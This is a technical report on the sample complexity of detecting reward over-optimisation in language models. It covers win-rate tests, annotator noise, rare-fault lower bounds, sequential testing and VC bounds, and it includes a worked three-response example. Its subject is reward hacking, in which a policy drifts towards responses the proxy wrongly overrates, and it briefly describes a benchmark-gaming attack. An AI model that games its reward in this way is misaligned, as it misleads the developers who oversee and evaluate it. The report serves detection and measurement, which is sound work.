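# How Many Human Preference Labels It Takes to Detect Reward Over-optimisation

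## What over-optimisation is and what a preference label can show

Developers often train a language model to maximise a score that stands in for what people want. Over-optimisation happens when the score keeps rising but the model stops getting better at what people want, or gets worse. Researchers also call this reward hacking, or treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score, or proxy reward, usually comes from a reward model, a second model fitted to human judgements that can rate any number of responses without further human input. Nobody directly observes the true reward, which is the quantity people want maximised, and the judgements that provide evidence about it can be expensive. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician reviewing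 a drafted clinical note. The number of such judgements needed to detect or prevent over-optimisation depends partly on how much information each one provides.

### From a pair of responses to a score

A preference label records one person's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that choice, which is at most one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was, whether the person chose it for the name or the advice, or whether either answer was any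 good.

Turning many such bits into scores takes an assumption about how labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If their scores differ by 1, the better response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 0.1, it has a 52.5% chance (own calculations). The label edge g is that chance minus one half, so it is 0.23 for a difference of 1 and 0.025 for a difference of 0.1. Labels on nearly equal responses are therefore mostly noise. Real labels can also violate the Bradley–Terry assumption.

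Given n labels, with yᵢ⁺ the preferred response and yᵢ⁻ the other one, developers choose the scores that make the observed labels most probable. That means maximising the log-likelihood

Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

In practice, researchers replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with a head that outputs a single number, then train the whole model on the labels. If they train only the head, the problem reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, each with 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several other designs, and pipelines in which a language model supplies the labels instead of a person.

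Only differences between scores enter the likelihood, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes this point for a constant shift in general. Since each label compares two responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If an answer about South Africa scores 2 and a poem scores 1, we therefore can't tell from the scores which is better, and a score of zero does not mean "neutral". In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made reward models comparable by shifting each one's scores so that the model they started from scored zero on average.

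The noise in the labels sets the scale of the scores. If people always picked the better response, multiplying a correctly ordered set of scores by ten would improve the fit, so the labels would show the order of the responses but not the distances between them.

### Two ways to maximise the score

The base policy is the language model before it is optimised against the proxy reward. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-N, which draws N responses to each prompt from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the base policy. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Lowercase n is the number of labels.

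The other common method changes the model itself, with a penalty for straying from the base policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence: take responses from the optimised policy, and average the logarithm of how many times more probable that policy makes them than the base policy π₀ did. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the inverse temperature. The solution has a closed form:

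π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add to one. Written in terms of π_β, the objective is (1/β) × [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_β)]. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β maximises the objective.

The formula multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(β × the difference in their scores). At β = 0 the base policy is unchanged. At very large β nearly all the probability is on the top-scoring response, however unlikely it was under the base policy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that real training only approximates this formula, because computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible text. Most of the theory still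 assumes that training follows the formula exactly, which Dandapanthula and colleagues call a simplifying assumption.

The unknown constant for each prompt does not affect either method. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, which all share the constant, and in the formula for π_β the constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and Z(x).

KL divergence also gives a rough common measure of how strongly each method optimises. For best-of-N, the standard formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000. The divergence grows slowly because best-of-N can only choose among outputs the base policy already produces. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-N for a similar gain.

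### Over-optimisation is not the same as prediction error

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. For deciding when to stop optimising, it helps to widen this definition slightly to include gains in proxy reward that leave the true reward flat.

A reward model can get every score wrong without causing over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The ranking is still perfect, so best-of-N does no damage at any N. Random error does some harm, but it does not by itself make the true reward decline. Gao and colleagues worked out what happens when the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking the highest score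 partly selects for lucky noise, so the winner's score overstates its quality. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, the true reward keeps rising, by half a point for each extra point of proxy reward (own calculation from their formula).

A decline requires errors in the proxy reward for responses that optimisation makes more likely. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The rewards and base probabilities below come from that paper. The columns for β = 30 and β = 200 and the mean proxy rewards were calculated for this report from the formula for π_β.

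| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Base probability | Probability at β = 30 | Probability at β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.918 | 0.310 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.068 | 0.690 |
| Mean proxy reward | | | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.634 |
| Mean true reward | | | 0.743 | 0.862 | 0.555 |

The proxy reward is correctly higher for A than for B, but wrongly highest for C. This error hardly matters on the base policy's own output. When two responses drawn from that policy differ, they are A and B 92% of the time, so the reward model would score 92% accuracy in a test on such pairs (own calculation). Mild optimisation raises the true reward by moving probability from B to A. Once B's probability is close to zero, the proxy reward can increase further only by moving probability from A to C, which lowers the true reward towards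 0.4 in the limit. Under best-of-N sampling, the mean true reward also rises and then falls, peaking at 0.844 with N = 4 and dropping below the base policy's 0.743 from N = 19 onwards (own calculations).

In this example, the base policy lands in the region where the proxy is badly wrong with probability q = 0.02. The value of q strongly affects how many labels are needed, because only about 2% of labels on the base policy's output fall in that region.

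Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-N and a family of similar methods, under some regularity conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as optimisation gets stronger. So it can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. An early rise or fall therefore doesn't show what stronger optimisation will do.

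### Three questions that need different numbers of labels

The sample complexity of a task is the smallest number of labels n with which a procedure gets its error down to ε or less with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probability δ allows for unrepresentative draws of labels, so at δ = 0.05 the procedure may miss the target error in up to one draw in twenty. The target error ε is meaningful only once the kind of error is specified, and discussions of whether there are "enough labels" often confuse three different kinds.

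Someone may want to know whether a particular policy or reward model, fixed before the labels come in, is bad. To check a policy, one can show people pairs of responses, one from the optimised policy and one from the base policy, and count how often they prefer the base policy's response. All the labels go towards estimating this one proportion, and ε is the smallest loss worth noticing. The number of labels needed depends on the label edge g and on δ, but not on how many parameters the policy or reward model has. When checking a reward model on the base policy's output, the number also depends on q. In Gans's example, only about 4% of random pairs include response C (own calculation), so most of the labels go to pairs that cannot expose the fault.

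A different question is whether a reward learned from a class of models is close to the true reward. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) measures closeness as accuracy, the chance that the two rewards order a pair from a stated test distribution the same way. The labels have to be used to select the reward model as well as to test it. A rich class contains many candidates that fit any small set of labels by luck, and n has to be large enough to rule out luck for all of them at once. The required n therefore grows with the capacity of the class, which theorists often measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. If nothing limits the class, no finite number of labels is enough for every possible distribution of data.

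A developer usually cares whether the policy chosen by maximising the learned reward will be good. The natural measure of error is regret, the true reward lost compared with the best policy under consideration. High accuracy does not guarantee low regret, because accuracy is averaged over pairs from the test distribution and optimisation moves the policy away from that distribution. At β = 200 in the table, almost every pair of differing responses that the policy produces consists of A and C, and the reward model that scored 92% gets almost all of them wrong.

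Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express the problem through a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often a policy produces some responses than the base policy does. For a policy that always returns C, the coefficient is 1/0.02 = 50 (own calculation), so a mistake about C counts fifty times as much after optimisation as it did in the average over base-policy responses. They proved that, in the worst case, any method of selecting responses with an imperfect reward model incurs a loss that grows with both the model's average error and the coverage coefficient. When optimisation is strong, labels therefore have to reduce the average error further or come from a different set of responses.

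An inaccurate reward can also yield an excellent policy, as when it differs from the true reward by a large constant. Aouad and colleagues therefore separate how accurately the reward can be estimated from a given number of comparisons from how much true reward a policy learned from those comparisons can achieve.

### Why experiments replace people with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues explain that testing this on people is expensive because estimating a preference rate accurately takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve requires many measurements. They instead used a large, fixed reward model as the true reward. This gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters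 on the rest, and optimised against the proxies. They could then measure the gold score at every stage of optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, more than a million in total (own calculation), too many to pay people to label.

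The method sacrifices some realism. Most seriously, it leaves out the gap between labels and what people intend, an omission that Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. A person may prefer a response that only looks right, and a policy can learn to produce such responses. This cannot happen in a gold-model experiment, because the gold score is by definition the truth. They also note that reward models tend to be correlated with one another. Another language model's scores may well be easier for a proxy to imitate than human judgement, in which case the experiments would understate how many human labels the same result takes.

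The labels are also less noisy than human ones. A gold model that always picks its higher-scoring response has a label edge of 0.5, the maximum. Aouad and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with Bradley–Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels and so lowered the average edge to about 0.16 (own calculation). Human disagreement may not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as this noise does, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

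## Testing one finished policy or reward model

The simplest check is to have people compare the optimised policy's responses with those of a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the latest stretch of optimisation. If the extra optimisation made no difference, the newer policy should win half the comparisons. A win rate below half while the proxy reward is still rising is direct evidence of over-optimisation.

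### How many labels a win-rate test needs

Suppose the newer policy's true win rate has fallen from ½ to ½ − d. Near one half, a single label has a standard deviation of about ½, so the win rate observed in n independent labels has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, the true rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors past that threshold. So d must equal (1.96 + 0.84)/(2√n), which gives

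n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4d²) ≈ 1.96 / d².

Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 780 labels, and detecting a fall to 48% takes about 4,900 (own calculations). A developer who only cares about falls can use a one-sided test, which needs about 620 labels for the 5-point fall. All these tests miss a real fall one time in five. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the same formula but recommends 2.63/d² labels, which cuts misses to one in ten. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of bias in automatic judges, used that stricter setting and calculated that it takes about 114 observations to tell a 65% win rate from 50%.

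*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on one of its language models, describes human evaluations at this scale, each with 800 comparisons and about 65 annotators. That is enough to detect a fall of about 5 points, but not one of 2. Cohere compared each model with a fixed competitor. Detecting a 5-point difference between two checkpoints this way would take about 1,570 labels per checkpoint, or four times as many in total as comparing them directly (own calculations, treating the two sets of labels as independent).

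Ties and repeated annotators further increase the number of labels needed. The formula counts only labels that express a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study in which people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, 18% of the usable judgments were ties. At that rate, it takes about 950 judgments to get 780 decisive labels. Labels from the same person tend to resemble each other. If 65 people give 800 labels, each gives about 12, and a correlation of only 0.05 between one person's labels would make the 800 about as informative as 510 independent labels (own calculations).

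The number of labels a developer needs depends on how large a fall they want to detect. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. The median margin was 32 points, which 26 labels would detect, but a tenth of the pairs had margins of about 8 points or less and would need roughly 400 labels or more. Two checkpoints of the same policy probably differ less than two unrelated models do, so the small margins are the better guide. Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 labels. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in 50 labels implies a full study of about 731. But the standard error of that win rate is 7 points, so the pilot is too imprecise to distinguish a large difference from none (own calculation). It is safer to fix d in advance, as the smallest loss worth acting on.

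### Label noise and annotator agreement

The 780 labels are for a 5-point fall in the recorded win rate. If annotators sometimes choose the worse response, the recorded rate moves less than the true one. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the newer response really is better, and let each label be right with probability ½ + g. The recorded win rate is then

w(½ + g) + (1 − w)(½ − g) = ½ + 2g(w − ½).

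When labels are right 73% of the time, 2g is 0.46, so a 5-point fall in w appears as a 2.3-point fall in the labels. Detecting it takes about 3,700 labels, each on a different pair. Taking the majority of three people's labels on every pair would raise the accuracy to 82%, but the test would need about 5,700 labels on 1,900 pairs. A fixed number of labels is therefore better used on new pairs than on repeat opinions (own calculations).

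Researchers can't observe g because the true reward is hidden, so they report how often annotators agree. If two annotators make independent errors and each is right with probability ½ + g on every pair, they agree with probability A = ½ + 2g². Noise then multiplies the required number of labels by 1/(2A − 1).

Published agreement rates vary a lot. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. The dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found 71.4% agreement among experts who compared long research reports. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, agreement among people approached 80%. For *Memory-Aware Reward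 Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time, or 59% of the time for preferences they had first called slight. The last two columns of the table below are this report's own calculations.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied accuracy of a label | Labels to detect a 5-point true fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's participants and existing labels | 56.1% | 67% | 6,400 |
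| Researchers and annotators, HH-RLHF | 63% | 75% | 3,000 |
| Participants and themselves, three days later | 68.0% | 80% | 2,200 |
| Experts on research reports | 71.4% | 83% | 1,800 |
| Annotators in *TaP* | about 80% | 89% | 1,300 |

These conversions are rough and mostly optimistic. Annotators often make the same errors. If every annotator prefers the longer answer, they agree perfectly but are wrong whenever the shorter one is better. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes pairs in HH-RLHF where annotators chose verbose or misleading answers over accurate ones. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other over 90% of the time, more often than people did, which could reflect shared habits as easily as better judgement. Even without shared errors, accuracy varies between pairs, and a few easy pairs raise the agreement rate more than they raise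 the average edge. However, some disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a response, not from error.

Selection can also raise agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024), another preference dataset, collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most and had the vendor review them. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on Cohen's κ, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a κ of only 0.389 for preferences between HelpSteer2's responses, and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has a κ of 0.890. All these figures use a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so they can't be used in the formula for A. κ can also be misleadingly low. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items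 in a check and another accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a κ of zero. With almost no rejections, the check couldn't show whether the two would agree on a bad item.

The same noise complicates a direct test of a reward model, in which people label pairs and the developer counts how often the reward model's ranking matches. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. This bound is too low if the experts' errors are independent. A model that always picked the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time, because only the expert would make mistakes (own calculation). So a reward model that matches people as often as they match each other may still rank many pairs wrongly.

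Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. But reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% reversed. Detecting a 0.9-point drop from a known baseline near 65% would take more than 20,000 labels (own calculation). When half the labels were reversed, so that they carried no information, best-of-N selection with the reward model produced no gain as scored by a model trained on clean labels, though the proxy reward still rose with N.

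A win-rate test can need far fewer labels once the fault is common. One such test compares the policies at β = 200 and β = 30 in Gans's three-response example. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and people split evenly on identical responses, the more strongly optimised policy wins 42.5% of comparisons, and about 350 labels would be enough to detect the problem (own calculations). By then, though, the policy produces the bad response most of the time, so catching the fault earlier means finding it while it is still rare.

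### Faults in a rare region

Suppose the proxy is badly wrong in a region that the base policy reaches with probability q. The chance that m independent samples all miss the region is (1 − q)^m. Keeping that chance below δ takes about log(1/δ)/q samples, or about 3/q at 95% confidence. For q = 0.01, the exact number is 299. For response C in Gans's example, where q = 0.02, it is 149 responses, or 75 pairs (own calculations). Conversely, if annotators always recognise the fault and find none in 1,000 samples, then with 95% confidence the region has a probability below about 0.3%.

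No number of samples can rule out arbitrarily rare faults, because 3/q grows without limit as q shrinks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a failure as poor average performance on a group of inputs whose probability meets a minimum that the auditor must choose.

Seeing one case is rarely enough either, because one noisy label is weak evidence of which response is better. At an edge of g = 0.1, annotators choose the worse response 40% of the time. The developer therefore needs many labels from the region, and each takes about 1/q random draws to obtain.

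### How much of this cost is unavoidable

To find the smallest possible number of labels, we can suppose that the true reward is either r₁ or r₂. The two agree everywhere except on a region of probability q, where response A is better than response B under r₁ and worse under r₂. Annotators choose the better response in this region with probability ½ + g, so they choose A with probability ½ + g if r₁ is true and ½ − g if r₂ is true. Outside the region, the labels have the same distribution in both cases, so they can't help show which reward is true.

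The KL divergence between the two label distributions measures how much one label from the region helps to tell r₁ from r₂:

κ(g) = (½ + g) log[(½ + g)/(½ − g)] + (½ − g) log[(½ − g)/(½ + g)] = 4g·atanh(2g).

This κ is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. For small g, κ(g) is close to 8g². Divergence adds up over labels, and a randomly drawn prompt falls in the region with probability q, so n labels on random prompts give an expected total divergence of nqκ(g). Choosing what to ask based on earlier answers doesn't raise this total, because each new prompt is still drawn at random.

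A standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, turns this total into a probability of error. Any method of choosing between r₁ and r₂ is wrong with probability at least ¼ exp(−nqκ(g)), averaged over the two cases. To bring the failure probability down to δ, a developer therefore needs

n ≥ log(1/(4δ)) / (q κ(g)),

which is of order 1/(q g²). Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives a bound of this form for preference labels. With q = 0.01 and g = 0.1, two of the values Gaikwad proposes for simulations, κ(g) is 0.0811. A failure probability of 5% then requires at least 1,985 labels (own calculation).

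Gaikwad states the result in terms of regret. If acting on the wrong reward loses γ of true reward, averaged over all prompts, then the worst-case regret is at least (γ/4) exp(−nqκ(g)). Since rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1 and the candidates differ only in the region, γ is at most q. At q = 0.01, acting on the wrong reward therefore loses at most 0.01 of true reward on average. That loss may be tolerable when the region is a set of prompts, as it is in the paper, because optimising the policy doesn't change what users ask. When the region is a set of responses, optimisation can make those responses far more common, which increases the loss.

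The exponential in the bound means that the error can shrink exponentially as labels accumulate, so the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In the example, each halving of the permitted error adds about 855 labels to the minimum (own calculation). The factors 1/q and 1/g² increase the number of labels much more.

### Prompts drawn and labels paid for

The bound counts randomly drawn prompts, which equals the number of labels only if people label every prompt. Gaikwad also considers an oracle that detects perfectly whether a prompt lies in the region before anyone labels it. The developer can then discard the prompts outside the region, collect T labels on those inside it and go with the majority. The majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tg²), so T = log(1/δ)/(2g²) labels are enough. For g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the developer draws about 15,000 prompts, which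 Gaikwad calls "queries", but pays for only 150 labels.

An exact binomial calculation lowers the number of labels needed from 150 to 67. If the developer stops as soon as one response leads by eight labels, the average falls to 37. The table compares the options for q = 0.01, g = 0.1 and a failure probability of at most 5%. All figures were calculated for this report, and most are rounded.

| Procedure | Labels paid for | Prompts drawn |
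|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method that labels every prompt | 1,985 | 1,985 |
| Label every prompt, then count only labels from the region | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| Label only flagged prompts, fixed number | 67 | 6,700 |
| Label only flagged prompts, stop at a lead of eight | 37 on average | 3,700 on average |
| Label every prompt and take the majority of all labels | 676,000 | 676,000 |

The last row assumes that nobody knows where the region is, even after labelling, and that labels elsewhere are evenly split. The region then shifts the overall rate by only qg, a tenth of a percentage point, so the number of labels needed is of order 1/(qg)². This applies to an ordinary win-rate test when a fault is rare. The lower bound of order 1/(q g²) assumes that the developer knows which labels to look at. Better sampling can also draw more examples from the region, and real detectors make mistakes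 that would add to the 37 or 67 labels.

### An error in the published construction

As written, Gaikwad's construction does not support these conclusions. Between the two cases, the paper reverses which response is better in the region and also changes the chance that a label is right from ½ + g to ½ − g. In the first case, A is better and annotators choose A with probability ½ + g. In the second, B is better but annotators choose B with probability ½ − g, so they still choose A with probability ½ + g. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both cases, the divergence is zero, and no number of labels can tell the cases apart. The stated lower bound would still be true, though much too weak, but the claim that an oracle solves the problem would be false.

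The repair is to keep the labels right with probability ½ + g in both cases, as in the derivation above. Gaikwad's formula for κ(g) is then correct, and the later steps hold. But Gaikwad presents the theorem as a result on systematically biased feedback, and the repaired version is about labels that are noisy but not systematically biased, and informative only in a rare region. More labels solve that problem. If labels in the region might instead be wrong more often than right, and there is no other way to tell whether they are, the original construction applies and more labels of the same kind never help. The paper describes simulations but reports no results from them.

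### Looking more than once

The counts so far are for a single test, but a developer usually wants to test many checkpoints. Ten separate tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time even if no checkpoint is worse. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, k. Detecting a 5-point fall then takes about 1,330 labels per checkpoint for k = 10 and 1,870 for k = 100, compared with 780 for one test (own calculations). The number per checkpoint grows only with log k, but the total is k times that number if every checkpoint needs its own labels.

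Checking the result repeatedly as labels come in causes a similar problem. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a ranking of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results arrived. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the error rate was below 4%. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who checks an ordinary p-value indefinitely will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

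Some tests work like a series of bets and remain valid however often the developer checks the results. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and, before each label, bets 10% of the current total that the annotator will prefer the earlier checkpoint. The total grows by 10% after a correct bet and shrinks by 10% after a wrong one. If the newer policy is at least as good, every bet is fair or unfavourable, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check after every label and raise the alarm if the total reaches 20. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-processes suit step-by-step decisions because evidence from successive rounds can be multiplied together, while an ordinary p-value loses its guarantee once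 earlier results influence the next test.

For a fall to exactly 45%, this bet raises the alarm after about 600 labels on average. An 80% chance of an alarm takes about 870 labels, compared with 620 for a one-sided test with a single look (own calculations). Bets of 10% are ideal for a 5-point fall. Khosravi and Huo avoid having to guess the best bet size by averaging over five sizes, from 3% to 50%. Their method ranks models by their scores on shared test questions, so its results don't transfer directly to preference labels, but there too, continuous validity came with only a small loss of performance. At a planned look halfway through the data, their method matched or beat the strongest conventional method on five of six benchmarks, though conventional methods did better at earlier planned looks.

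The same running total can continue from one checkpoint to the next, with no correction for k, if the aim is to detect whether any checkpoint so far has become worse than a fixed reference. However, over-optimisation often follows a period of real improvement, during which the total shrinks. After 200 labels at a 55% win rate, the total would typically be about 0.05, and a later fall in the win rate would take roughly twice as long to detect (own calculation). Zhou and colleagues built versions that also look for a change partway through. Their tests let an auditor choose where to sample next based on earlier results, and sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Passing such an audit shows that a system is sound only if the auditor's search would eventually have found a fault if there were one.

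Reusing labels is a separate risk, mainly for reward models. A new policy generates new responses, which need new labels, but a developer can score any number of reward models on the same labelled pairs. Suppose 30 equally good reward models, each 70% accurate, are tested on 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 73% by luck (own calculation). The best score can overstate accuracy by even more if the developer uses each result to design the next model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) compares how large a test set has to be in the worst case. Tracking only the best score among k such models needs a test set that grows with log k, while estimating every score the developer asks about needs one that grows with √k. Tracking the best score also needs a test set that grows with √k when users can weight many criteria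 differently, because there are then many ways to be the best.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a winning submission. In 95% of trials where the feedback covered separate tasks, the attacker came first on the reused test set but not on fresh data. This happened in 49% of trials when the feedback showed only new overall records.

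Ordinary tuning seems to do far less damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and compared choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Using the test set inflated the scores, and the inflation was detectable after only three to 13 settings. But it was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of models hardly changed. However, each search covered only 30 random settings and did not adapt to earlier scores. A pipeline that revises a reward model after every test result is closer to the situation Allouah and Duchi studied, so its developer should keep a set of labels that is not used in the revisions.

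## Learning a reward from labels: the effect of model capacity

Learning a reward model takes more labels than testing one because the developer keeps whichever model matches the labels best, and a good match is partly luck. Suppose 1,000 independent rules for comparing responses are all no better than coin flips, and ten labels arrive. A rule picked in advance matches all ten about one time in 1,000. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 rules matches all ten is 62% (own calculation), and training would select that rule. The more varied the rules training can choose from, the more labels it takes to rule out a lucky match.

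### Rewards as comparison rules

A label tests only which of two responses scores higher, so each reward r can be replaced by the rule it implies:

h(x, y, y′) = sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a learned reward's error as the chance that it disagrees with the label on a pair drawn from a stated distribution.

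A class of rules shatters a set of comparisons if it can label them in every possible way. The size of the largest such set is the class's VC dimension, written d from here on (d no longer means a fall in the win rate). Within a shattered set, labels on some comparisons give no information about the others, because the class contains rules that fit the known labels and label the rest in every possible way.

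Rules that come from scores are less varied than rules in general, because no scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. No class of rewards can therefore shatter the three pairs formed by three responses. A class that can give any scores to eight responses to one prompt has a VC dimension of only 7, because any eight of the 28 pairs include some that form a loop, as A–B, B–C and C–A do. Each new prompt with eight responses adds another 7, so the VC dimension is infinite if neither the number of prompts nor the scores are restricted.

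The simplest restriction is a linear score, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d features of the response and the weights θ are learned. The comparison rule is then sign(θ · z), where z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). If d comparisons have linearly independent vectors z, the equations θ · zᵢ = ±1 have a solution for every choice of signs, so the class shatters them. Any d + 1 vectors satisfy some equation Σ aᵢzᵢ = 0 with at least one positive aᵢ. Suppose each comparison is labelled with the sign of its aᵢ. A θ that produced those labels would make Σ aᵢ(θ · zᵢ) positive, but the sum must be zero, so no θ produces them. The VC dimension is therefore d if no feature is redundant. If only the last layer of LLaMA 7B is trained, the reward model has 4,096 features and a VC dimension of at most 4,096.

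### What the classical bounds require

Suppose first that some rule in the class matches every label. A rule with an error above ε matches n labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so for one fixed rule, 59 labels are enough at ε = δ = 0.05. Training needs this to hold for all the rules at once. The number of rules may be infinite, but a class with VC dimension d can label n comparisons in at most (en/d)^d different ways, where e ≈ 2.718. For d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, that is about 2^8,087 ways out of a possible 2^100,000 (own calculation). Allowing for luck in each of them leads to a requirement of order

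(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

When no rule matches every label, training can only look for the rule with the lowest error. The standard argument is uniform convergence: with enough labels, every rule's error on the training labels is close to its error on new pairs, so the rule that does best in training is nearly the best in the class. Here ε is the error in excess of the best rule's, and the requirement is of order

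(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

These formulas leave out constant factors, which can be large but are small for a linear score and noiseless labels. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues studied an expert who always picks the option with the highest linear score in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026). A noiseless preference label is the special case with two options. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a suitably chosen θ that fits all n labels has an error of at most 2(d + log(1/δ))/n, if ties don't count as errors. They also proved that no method that fits every label can improve on the order d/n.

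The table applies the formulas to d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05. All the numbers are this report's own calculations. The two rows for "any class" use standard textbook constants. The first uses (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε), and the second uses a gap between training and true error of √(2d log(en/d)/n) plus smaller terms.

| Task | Labels |
|---|---|
| Check one fixed rule that makes no mistakes | 59 |
| Estimate the error of one fixed rule to within 0.05 (one-sided) | 600 |
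| Learn when some rule is perfect, order only | 60,000 |
| The same, linear score, constants of Fatemi and colleagues | 40,000 |
| The same, any class, textbook constants | 1.3 million |
| Learn when no rule is perfect, order only | 401,000 |
| The same, any class, textbook constants | 8.3 million |

Even the 40,000 is conservative, since an exact binomial formula in the same paper gives about 21,000 (own calculation). The classical bounds are therefore useful for showing how the number of labels needed scales, but not for deciding how many to collect. Doubling d roughly doubles the number, and halving ε roughly doubles it if some rule is perfect and quadruples it otherwise.

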